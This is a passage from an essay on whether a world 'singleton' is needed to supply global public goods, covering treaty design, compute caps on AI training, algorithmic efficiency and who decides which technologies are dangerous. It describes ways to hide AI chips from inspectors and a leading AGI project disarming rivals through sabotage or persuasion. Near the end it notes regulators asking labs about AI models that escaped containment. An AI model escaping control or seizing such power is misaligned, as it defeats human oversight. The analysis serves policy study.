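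Treaty design explains only part of the difference. Anomaly notes that manufacturers had fairly cheap substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, while clean energy was much more expensive than fossil fuels at the time. Pisani-Ferry (2020), in *Global Collective Action*, writes that an ideal response to climate change would include coercive global governance, but argues for minimalist strategies. If clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil fuels, states will need much less coercion.

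### Nuclear tests and common standards

Mutual restraint requires states not to do something. If each state either holds back completely or doesn't, and a single breach ruins the result, the formula gives the same answer as the one for weakest-link goods. But often a breach only makes things somewhat worse, so partial restraint is still worth having.

Nuclear testing is one of these milder cases. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts the moratorium as a partial success that later failed. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground, where they were harder to detect. This fits CNA's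 finding that nuclear cooperation between great powers is more likely to last when cheating is hard to hide.

Restraint can spread widely without a top authority. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, observes that most states have legally given up nuclear weapons, even though nobody can predict what dangers those states will face. But the states that have kept nuclear weapons are the ones the others have most reason to fear.

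Coordination goods need the least authority. Sweden started driving on the right in 1967 to match its neighbours, without a global authority forcing it to. Aviation takes more planning. Pilots and controllers have to understand one another, so the International Civil Aviation Organization sets rules about which languages they must know. Airlines have their own reason to follow these rules, because ignoring them would endanger their aircraft.

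A well-chosen standard can sometimes replace policing. Oil tankers used to carry ballast water in their cargo tanks and flush the oily water into the sea. For decades governments tried to limit how much oil each ship released, but nobody could watch every ship. In the 1970s governments required separate ballast tanks instead. Inspectors can see whether a ship has these tanks, and ports can turn away ships without them. Once enough ports did so, a tanker without separate tanks had few places to go, and Barrett reports perfect compliance with the standard.

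### When one state can do too much

Most work on public goods is about why states do too little, but Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, examines a case in which one state might do too much. The case is solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect in 1991, lowering average temperatures by about half a degree. Weitzman cites a cost of around $8 billion a year to offset the warming projected for this century, an amount a medium-sized economy could afford. A country facing ruined harvests might therefore go ahead even if other countries feared it would disrupt their rainfall.

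Weitzman calls this the free-driver problem. If each country can cheaply add particles and nobody can easily cancel them out, the country that wants the most sets the amount for the whole world. The formula is a maximum, as it is for asteroid deflection, but everyone else may think the largest contribution is too large. He uses the word "gob" for something like this that is good for some people and bad for others.

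He proposes a world assembly in which countries vote in proportion to their populations. Raising the level of geoengineering would take three-quarters of the votes, and lowering it would take only a quarter. He chose three-quarters because he assumed that overshooting the right level does three times as much harm as undershooting it by the same amount. A small increase then does more good than harm only if the people who want it outnumber the rest by at least three to one.

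Suppose five countries of equal size want 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of cooling. Without any rules, the country that wants 10 imposes it on everyone. Under Weitzman's rule, four of the five would vote to go from 0 to 1, which is enough to pass. Only three would vote to go from 1 to 2, so the level stays at 1. This level also minimises total harm in his model, which assumes that people everywhere dislike errors to the same degree and differ only in how much cooling they want.

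The voting rule includes no way to stop the country that wants 10. Weitzman gives the assembly an executive arm that can penalise states for disobeying, but he admits the proposal is almost surely naive. A government desperate enough to try geoengineering alone might accept heavy penalties, but it would have to keep its aircraft flying in plain view for years. Other states would have time to bargain with it, pay it or ground its planes, so this problem may require collective force but not a permanent singleton.

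### Where compulsion matters most

The core functions of a minimal singleton fall into several of these classes. Preventing great-power war and arms races requires mutual restraint, but only from a handful of states. If each of nine nuclear powers is 99% likely to hold back, the chance that all nine do is about 91%. Limiting extreme warming is an aggregate effort. Ensuring that every state can stop its own people from committing mass murder is a weakest-link task, and so is most of the work of preventing the use of a weapon that is easy to make. If that weapon is a germ, however, the world could also need a new vaccine, which one laboratory could invent for everyone.

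Preventing a race for space, or stopping a group from exploiting a decisive lead, requires whoever is ahead to hold back, and one actor could settle the outcome for everyone. Steering evolution is the weakest fit for a global public good, and may be a gob, because people don't agree on which minds and ways of life are worth protecting. Anomaly criticises Barrett for similarly stretching the term to cover bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, when it is unclear how many people want such bans.

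The case for compulsion is strongest for weakest-link and mutual-restraint goods where one failure would be catastrophic, because nobody could correct the failure afterwards. *From Contract to Status*, a comment on work by the legal scholar Nico Krisch, also finds the typology useful for judging when international authority should act without every state's consent.

Force is a poor remedy for some weak links, however. SARS spread abroad in 2003 after the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret. This was partly a failure of law, because international rules at the time required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A poor country that misses an outbreak because it has no laboratories needs equipment and trained staff, and threatening it would achieve little. Force is more clearly useful against governments that could comply but refuse, or that pretend to comply.

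Payments and trade sanctions could weaken even this case. If they raised each state's reliability from 99% to 99.99%, the chance that all 195 complied would rise from 14% to about 98%. The best evidence against the need for a singleton would be a long record of poor, isolated and hostile states accepting inspections in return for money and market access, with inspectors able to detect cheating. Compliance by a few large, cooperative countries would be much weaker evidence, because a weakest-link good depends on the least cooperative country.

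The Montreal Protocol is encouraging, since every member of the United Nations eventually joined. But in 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen since about 2012, and later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of undetected cheating. Trade sanctions have little effect on a country that hardly trades. Payments can backfire if governments learn that they can build something dangerous and get paid to give it up.

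Bargains among states may also be getting harder to reach. Club de Madrid's *Governing Global Public Goods* (2026) says the postwar system led states to expect cooperation by default, and warns that this expectation is now reversing.

States can already use some compulsion without a singleton. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) studied competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He found that international law still mostly depends on consent, but that powerful states and informal groups increasingly work around the need for it, often in strongly hierarchical ways. The UN Security Council can also issue binding orders, and after the September 2001 attacks it required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism.

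Barrett doesn't go further and recommend a world government. He argues that peoples want different things and that no ideal method exists for combining their preferences, so nobody can presume that giving up sovereignty would leave the world better off. But the Security Council can't compel its five permanent members, because each can veto its decisions. All five have nuclear weapons, and any of them could commit a catastrophic breach of restraint.

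## Whether blocking rivals means capping computing power, wealth and growth

A singleton could compel the five permanent members of the Security Council only while none of them was strong enough to refuse, so all its other functions depend on blocking rivals. That function is also the most likely to expand, because almost anything that makes people richer or better informed might one day help them resist.

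### Three kinds of rival

One kind of rival could defeat the singleton in a war. To prevent this, the singleton would have to stop any region or likely alliance from having more force than it did. Because the threat depends on relative strength, the singleton could ignore small countries, and it could let large ones get rich as long as its own strength kept pace.

Another kind of rival could not win a war against the singleton but could escape its enforcement. A country of three million people might keep a dozen nuclear missiles in mountain tunnels and want only to be left alone. It would not threaten the singleton's supremacy, but the singleton might lose a dozen cities if it sent inspectors, so it would probably send none. To prevent such holdouts, the singleton would have to limit hidden weapons and deep bunkers in countries of every size, though it would not have to limit their wealth.

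A rival could also be anyone able to build a decisive weapon. If the weapon is a germ or a computer program, eight people in a rented laboratory might be able to build it, and limiting the size of economies would not stop them. Someone would have to decide which technologies were dangerous enough to restrict, and the singleton would then have to control the relevant materials, equipment and perhaps knowledge everywhere.

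Bostrom's definition requires a singleton to block any region that could win a war against it and anyone who could build a decisive weapon. The singleton could tolerate one holdout, but if most countries held out, it would have very little left to govern.

### A region that grows faster

A limit on relative strength starts to look strict when one region pulls ahead. Suppose a region has a tenth of the world's resources and increases them by 30% a year, while everyone else's grow by 10%. It matches the rest of the world combined after *t* years, where 0.1 × 1.3ᵗ = 0.9 × 1.1ᵗ, so *t* = ln 9 / ln(1.3/1.1), or about 13 years.

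Both rates are far above today's. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. At more familiar rates of 6% and 3%, the same region would need about 77 years. But large shifts do happen. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

The singleton would be in trouble well before year 13. If it devotes 5% of the world's resources to its forces, the region must at first devote half of its own resources to match them. Once the region has half of the world's resources, it need devote only a tenth of its own. Yet the region may have done nothing except build factories and schools, so a singleton that intervened would be punishing people who had broken no rule.

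The example also assumes that the two growth rates stay the same for 13 years, but they might change. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) modelled two economies competing in advanced AI, using thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, the follower copied the leader's technology and caught up. In others, a modest lead kept growing even without rapidly self-improving AI, because wider use of AI produced data for better AI and the profits paid for more hardware.

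Sytsma also found that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. A singleton would have a similar reason to act early, but after five years the region in the example has only a fifth of the world's resources, and nobody can yet be sure that its lead will last.

The singleton would have four main options.

| Option | What happens in the example | Control the singleton needs |
|---|---|---|
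| Cap growth | The region holds its growth to 10% | Measuring whole economies and stopping investment above the limit |
| Tax growth | The singleton takes two-thirds of the region's gain each year | Audits, tax collectors and the power to seize assets |
| Share growth | The region gives 60% of its gain to everyone else, and all grow by 12% | The power to order transfers, or to make inventors license their discoveries |
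| Keep a lead only in decisive technologies | The region grows freely but stays behind in the few fields that could win a war | Inspection of those fields and a large research programme of its own |

The 60% sharing figure comes from keeping the region at a tenth of the total. If the world starts with 100 units, the region's 10 become 13 and everyone else's 90 become 99, for a total of 112. The region then hands over 1.8 of the 3 units it gained and keeps 11.2.

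A cap on growth seems the worst of these, since it would deprive people of medicines and houses they could have had. A tax preserves more of the gain but gives the singleton a growing income, even though it is supposed to stay small. Sharing avoids that, but people who kept only 40% of what they gained would probably invest less.

Sharing inventions might require the least interference. Forethought expects advanced AI to spread this way by default. For example, American AI companies would sell systems abroad to direct workers in German factories, and many of the resulting robots would be in Germany. A singleton might then only have to stop a leading region from hoarding its discoveries. But it would hardly want everyone to have discoveries that make weapons easier to build, so it would still have to control a few technologies directly.

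### Computing power as the test case

Computing power is a good test of whether a singleton could limit one thing and leave the rest alone. Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, usually on thousands of specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and another, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Because so few companies can make them, AI chips are more like enriched uranium than like glass and batteries.

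*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews some other proposals that would let only a central international laboratory train models above a certain size, which would be a way to keep a lead in one decisive technology.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote one of the most detailed drafts. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that superintelligence built before anyone knows how to control it could kill everyone. They want to prevent it for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each would check the other, so neither would be a singleton. But a singleton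 that wanted to stop anyone from building superintelligence could adopt the same rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

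The ban is strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would have been illegal.

Coalition governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that defied the rules, and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means.

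Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips and police known sites, because they could halt production or cut off the power if all else failed. Hidden chips are harder to police. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. But a site with 1,000 has much the same cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit into a 12-metre container. Researchers could not trace the owners of perhaps a million of the world's 20 million leading AI chips.

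If an H100 chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a container of 100 chips could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 230 days. Sixteen chips would take about four years, which is a good reason to set the limit on chips that low. But with such a low limit, a rule about giant data centres could lead to searches of ordinary buildings.

### How the cap leaks

The number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms let developers produce an equally capable model with fewer of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using scores on 38 sets of test questions, and assumed that

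*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is the benefit of using more operations and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Llama models, each trained in one way at several sizes, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

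At that rate, a training run that once took 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times Scher and colleagues' limit, would take 10²⁶ / 6³, or about 5 × 10²³, three years later. It would then need only approval and monitoring. After a little over five years in total, it would need neither.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama families gave different values of *k*. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain each year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of a threefold gain.

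| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years, starting from 10²⁶ | Time until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | Never |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 years |

Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why this may be wrong. The paper gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many techniques are like this, someone with a hidden container will benefit less from discoveries at large laboratories than the sixfold figure suggests.

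Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training, for example by teaching it to use tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that such methods add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. A limit on the main training run alone would not prevent these gains.

Recent experience suggests that a cap on computing power would miss much of the growth in AI capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains. Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable models at the time. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training only above 10²⁷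 operations, so neither would have stopped those models.

Regulators could limit how well a model performs instead of how many computing operations go into it. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Such a limit would account for better algorithms. But pretraining loss doesn't measure gains from the second stage, in which developers train a model by rewarding good answers, so a model could stay within the limit and still become more capable. Inspectors would also have to test the model itself rather than count chips in a building.

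### From chips to ideas

Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must also restrict research. If the computing power needed to build dangerous AI keeps falling, they argue, home computers will eventually be enough, and monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven. An approach quite different from current AI might need far fewer chips.

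The proposal would ban only research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification. By its estimate, thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and governments would keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. That is far fewer people than own a computer, but monitoring them would be very different from inspecting data centres, because governments would be asking scientists what they had been thinking about.

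Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think a few people controlling superintelligence would be a far greater danger to freedom. They may be right, though a singleton would have less reason to let the restrictions end than two superpowers that distrust each other.

A tighter limit on chips might reduce the need for a ban on ideas, because researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to *L*^0.55 × *R*^0.45, where *L* is research labour and *R* is the computing power available for experiments. If a treaty cut *R* to a hundredth and *L* stayed the same, the rate of progress would fall to about an eighth. The sixfold yearly gain would become a gain of about 25%, and the operations needed would take 20 years,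 rather than two and a half, to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴.

The formula may not hold for such a drastic cut, and AI could increase research labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below half, because Anthropic also had good reason to expand its computing power for experiments. Even so, AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so as they replace human researchers, inspectors could control more of the research by controlling the chips.

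This would slow new discoveries without stopping old ones from spreading. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. If a few pages in a safety report can do that, a singleton that relied on secrecy would have to control publications as well as laboratories.

### How a leading project could become the singleton

The first project to build AGI might acquire the power to impose such controls without planning to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) supposes that the project can make its AI obey instructions. Someone then has to decide whose instructions it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI soon leads to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop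 anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could then decide whether to keep this power or give it away.

A private company is less likely than a government to get this far, because its own government could seize the project first. Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country, because the others could resist if one government turned authoritarian. Its recommendations are tentative, and it does not claim they are best all things considered.

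The coalition would agree on interim terms and commit to renegotiating them after a fixed number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. By then its members would have had more time to think, with AI to help them. But a board with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the deadline, and nobody outside could enforce it. Renegotiation would therefore depend on the member governments keeping enough control over the project, and over one another, to make the board meet the deadline.

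Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries did not have far more power per person than large ones. Fixed shares would stop a country from gaining votes by rapidly increasing its population, including its digital minds. But the fast-growing region would still have a tenth of the votes when it held half of the resources, and might then prefer to leave.

Forethought warns that frightened governments outside the coalition might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project unless they receive major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. But like Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference, these guarantees are hard to combine with blocking rivals, because the coalition would still want to know what happens in other countries' data centres.

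### Doing without caps

A secure lead is the main alternative to a cap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the view that once AI does most AI research, even a small lead will keep growing. A singleton with such a lead could let other people buy chips and study whatever they liked. Better algorithms, which would weaken a cap, would hardly matter here, because the singleton could run them on more chips and stay just as far ahead. But everyone would live under an authority whose capability kept growing.

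This lead could hold off a region trying to defeat the singleton, but not a small group trying to release a germ. An AI able to design the germ would stay dangerous however much the singleton's own AI improved. The lead would then help only if the singleton could use it to develop protection, such as a vaccine, before too many people died.

Technology that makes defence easier than attack might help with both dangers, but general improvements in defence could also turn would-be conquerors into holdouts. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, a singleton can safely let a region become twice as strong as itself. But if the region uses the same technology, the singleton needs three times the region's strength to enforce anything there. Clean indoor air and fast vaccines avoid this problem because they protect people from germs without making any government harder to inspect.

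Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough. They expect at least one new weapon to be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against, and they note that attackers may act before defences are ready. This worry is serious for biological weapons but harder to judge for weapons that only a superintelligence could invent.

Researchers could collect some of the evidence needed to choose between caps and their alternatives. Sytsma suggests tracking how fast AI use spreads, how much each side invests in hardware and how much AI improves through use. If followers kept catching up even after AI did most of the research, a singleton could not count on a secure lead. Davidson asks AI companies to publish their data on algorithmic progress, and they could also publish tests of the same algorithm at several scales. If most algorithmic gains disappeared in small training runs, a cap on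 chips might last for decades without a ban on research.

Governments could test defences by giving one team the best AI available and another team AI three years older, then seeing whether the second team could still get a simulated attack past the first. They could also hide a few containers of chips and send inspectors to find them. If the inspectors kept failing, a singleton that relied on a cap would have to search many more buildings or depend on its defences.

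## Who decides which new technologies are dangerous

Inspectors search for hidden chips because someone has already decided that chips are worth controlling. A charter could settle such questions once, by listing the technologies the singleton may ban. Everyone would know what was forbidden, and the singleton would have no authority to forbid anything else.

But a list covers only the dangers its writers knew about. In March 2018, attackers in England poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, which list chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check, did not include any Novichok. According to Sanders-Zakre (2019), states had not approved any change to the schedule of the most dangerous chemicals since the treaty took effect in 1997. They added Novichoks in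 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that the new entries did not cover.

A list can also keep a technology banned for too long. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) argues that the danger of an invention depends on what surrounds it. Fire is less dangerous where people have fire-retardant materials and fire brigades, and whether a germ starts a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems cope with it. A new vaccine might make a germ that deserved its ban in 2050 harmless by 2080, and a new invention might make an ordinary machine dangerous when the two are used together. The Americans who divided atomic activities into safe and dangerous ones in 1946 expected to move the boundary.

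Someone therefore has to update the list, and this may be the broadest power of all. If the charter lets the singleton add any technology that "could help to devastate civilisation", it could plausibly add encrypted messaging, which could help plotters, and cheap rockets, which could carry warheads. The singleton also has a stake in these decisions, because it has to block rivals and its officials may see a danger in anything that helps people hide from inspectors. A singleton with one function could end up controlling more than one with twenty functions if only the first can add to its list.

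### Deciding one's own powers

German lawyers call the authority to decide the extent of one's own authority *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, or competence over competence. Mild forms of it are common. For example, the International Court of Justice decides disputes about its own jurisdiction, because otherwise a government could stop any case by denying that the court could hear it.

The stronger form is the authority to give oneself new powers. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1993 that the member states had not given the European Union this authority, and it reserved the right to decide whether EU bodies had gone too far. In 2020 it ruled that the European Central Bank had exceeded its powers by buying government bonds without properly justifying the programme, even though the EU's own court had approved it. No higher court could settle the disagreement, but the bank supplied more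 reasons, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases went on. Europe could leave the question of final authority open because neither side could simply impose its answer, whereas a singleton could impose its own if a national court ruled that it had exceeded its mandate.

Carl Schmitt argued in 1922 that no constitution can describe every emergency in advance, so someone must decide when one has arrived and what to do about it. He thought that whoever decides on this exception is the real sovereign, whatever the constitution says about normal times. Dufek applied this claim to asteroids, but it fits new technologies even better. On this view, whoever may declare an unforeseen invention to be an emergency rules over everyone who invents things.

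One standard objection to Schmitt comes from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who held that people have legal authority only because a rule gives it to them, so an emergency decision is still a use of law. Schmitt could reply that the rule does not specify what they must decide. Another objection is that a constitution can divide the decision among several bodies even if its drafters could not foresee the emergency. In Germany, a state of defence normally requires a two-thirds vote in parliament and the consent of the chamber that represents the federal states. The two chambers can end it at any time, and the constitutional court keeps working throughout, so it is hard to say who Schmitt's sovereign would be.

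The third objection is that a decision achieves nothing unless other people obey it. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Members of parliament got past the soldiers around their building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court later removed him from office.

These objections show that Schmitt was wrong about many states. But they depend on courts, parliaments and soldiers being able to refuse to cooperate. A singleton that used machines to enforce its decisions would be less vulnerable to disobedience, so his claim is closer to true for a singleton of that kind.

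### Screening a thousand inventions

Even an honest authority would ban many harmless things. Suppose that one of 1,000 new technologies is catastrophic. The authority has a test that catches 99% of dangerous technologies and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average it flags 0.99 dangerous technologies and 0.05 × 999, or about 50, safe ones. The chance that a flagged technology is really dangerous is

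0.99 / (0.99 + 49.95) ≈ 1.9%.

If the authority bans everything it flags, it bans about 50 harmless technologies for each dangerous one.

Banning everything the test flags might still be worthwhile. Let *B* be the loss from banning one harmless technology and *L* the loss from allowing the catastrophic one. The expected loss from banning everything flagged is about 50*B* + 0.01*L*, since the test misses the dangerous technology 1% of the time. The expected loss from allowing everything is *L*. Banning is therefore better if the catastrophe is more than about 50 times as bad as losing a harmless technology.

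Suppose that instead of banning each flagged technology permanently, the authority holds it for two years and then tests it again, with an independent test of the same accuracy. About 47 of the 50 harmless technologies are released after the second test, and two or three stay banned. If a technology would otherwise have been useful for forty years, a two-year hold loses about a twentieth as much of its benefit as a ban. The total expected loss is then about 5*B* + 0.02*L*. The holds cut the loss from restricting harmless technologies by nine-tenths but double the chance of releasing the catastrophic one.

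| How many times worse the catastrophe is than one wrongful ban | Policy with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 | Allow everything |
| 5 to about 4,500 | Hold what the test flags, then test again |
| About 4,500 to 95,000 | Ban everything the test flags |
| More than about 95,000 | Ban all 1,000, whatever the test shows |

The threshold in the bottom row is alarmingly easy to reach. Fifteen per cent of the world's population is about 1.2 billion people, and most inventions would not save even one life. But the calculations assume that one technology in 1,000 is catastrophic, which is far too high for inventions in general. Patent offices grant about two million patents a year, and none of those inventions has devastated civilisation. If the true figure were one in a million, every threshold in the table would be about a thousand times higher. Nobody knows the true figure,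 so an authority that wanted to ban more technologies could choose a high estimate.

The authority would do better to narrow the list of technologies before testing them. Bostrom suggests that people can sometimes tell that an invention will be dangerous before anyone makes it. His example is the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce in a small plant. If clues like this reduced the 1,000 technologies to 20, including the dangerous one, the same test would flag about one harmless technology for each dangerous one.

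A hold also works only if everyone observes it. Bostrom imagines that the scientists building the first atomic bomb had found a 1% chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler would not. A singleton could make everyone wait, which no group of rivals can reliably do. This is a strong argument for giving it some power over new technologies, though more for a power to delay them than to ban them. The second test must also be independent. If both teams share a mistaken assumption, like the one about lithium before Castle Bravo, the second team may repeat the first team's mistake two years later.

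### Chemicals, drugs and AI models

Governments already work together to classify chemicals, drugs and AI models. The Chemical Weapons Convention has two rows in the table because it combines a general ban with schedules.

| System | Who decides | Standard | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons ban | Each state under its own law, with international bodies overseeing compliance | The purpose of a toxic chemical, and whether its type and quantity fit that purpose | A defendant, in national courts |
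| Chemical weapons schedules | Member states | Toxicity, history as a weapon and peaceful uses | Any member state can object to a recommendation; companies cannot |
| UN drug schedules | A commission of 53 states, advised by the World Health Organization | Likely abuse and harm, along with medical usefulness | Any state in the treaty can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review |
| EU rules for the most advanced AI models | The European Commission | Capabilities or impact on a par with the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | The developer can contest the classification before the Commission and in the EU's courts |

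The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons even if its schedules do not list them. Under the definitions published by the OPCW, which carries out the treaty's inspections, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Chlorine, for example, is legal in a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. The schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons (OPCW, 2019). The Novichok that poisoned the Skripals was therefore already illegal, although its absence from the schedules weakened inspection.

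The schedules are slow to change. Under *Article XV* of the convention, any state can propose a change, and an Executive Council of member states makes a recommendation. The recommendation passes if nobody objects within 90 days. Otherwise, all member states decide at their next conference. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days later. Russia objected to the Novichok proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, but according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, it changed its position after the others accepted Russia's own additions. The process took 27 months from the attack on the Skripals. Even so, UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) describes the agreement as important cooperation at a time when states were openly accusing one another of breaking the treaty.

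International drug law depends more on lists. Under the treaties of 1961 and 1971, experts at the World Health Organization assess a substance, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on whether to control it. The experts' medical findings carry special weight under the 1971 treaty, but states can also consider economic and social factors. Chemists can slightly alter a molecule and sell a substitute that is not on any list, and governments have reported more than a thousand new substances since the late 2000s. But the treaties let the commission impose provisional controls while it waits for the experts' assessment, much like the temporary holds in the screening example.

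Taking something off a list can be harder than adding it. The 1961 treaty put cannabis in a schedule for especially harmful drugs with little medical value. The commission removed it from that schedule in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, but kept it under the treaty's other controls. Patients who might have benefited from an earlier removal had no right to appeal to the commission, so they had to persuade a government to act for them.

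The EU's AI Act gives a single executive body, the European Commission, much more discretion. *Article 51*, in the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Classification brings duties such as testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents, but it does not ban the model.

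A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. *Article 52*, on the European Commission's site, lets the developer argue that its model is an exception. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The developer can also sue in the EU's courts without waiting.

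The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is already out of date in two ways. First, developers now use so much computing power that ordinary models exceed it. The EU's code of practice was drafted on the assumption that the strictest duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but artificialintelligenceact.eu cites estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. Second, better algorithms let capable models stay below the threshold, just as they would with a cap on computing power.

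The law requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The EU amended the Act this year but left the threshold unchanged. Enforcement began on 2 August, and the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, notes that the Commission has few people to evaluate models. By late November, officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular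 meeting*.

The Commission can also amend the criteria it uses to designate models, so it has a little power to decide how far its own power extends. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal from the Commission's own research centre to treat the number of people using a model as a key indicator. That may be sensible, since a popular model can affect a whole society, but it would extend the category from unusually capable models to merely popular ones. The European Parliament or the member governments can block the Commission's amendments, and judges can annul its decisions. A singleton would be subject to such checks only if it accepted them.

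A singleton could not simply copy the EU's standard, which compares models with the most advanced ones "at any given point in time", in the European Commission's words. That standard suits a regulator that wants to concentrate on a few leading companies, but a model that can help someone design a plague does not become safer because a more advanced one has appeared.

### Four ways to assign the decision

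A charter could include a fixed list of dangerous technologies, or it could state a criterion and let a court apply it. It could also let experts propose bans that states can veto, or leave the decision to the enforcer.

| Design | Speed | Likely errors | Breadth of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Immediate for listed items; very slow for new ones | Misses new dangers and keeps outdated bans | Narrowest |
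| Criterion applied by a court | Months or years, though a court can order a temporary stop within days | Judges may misunderstand the science, but they hear both sides | As wide as the criterion, and judges may stretch it |
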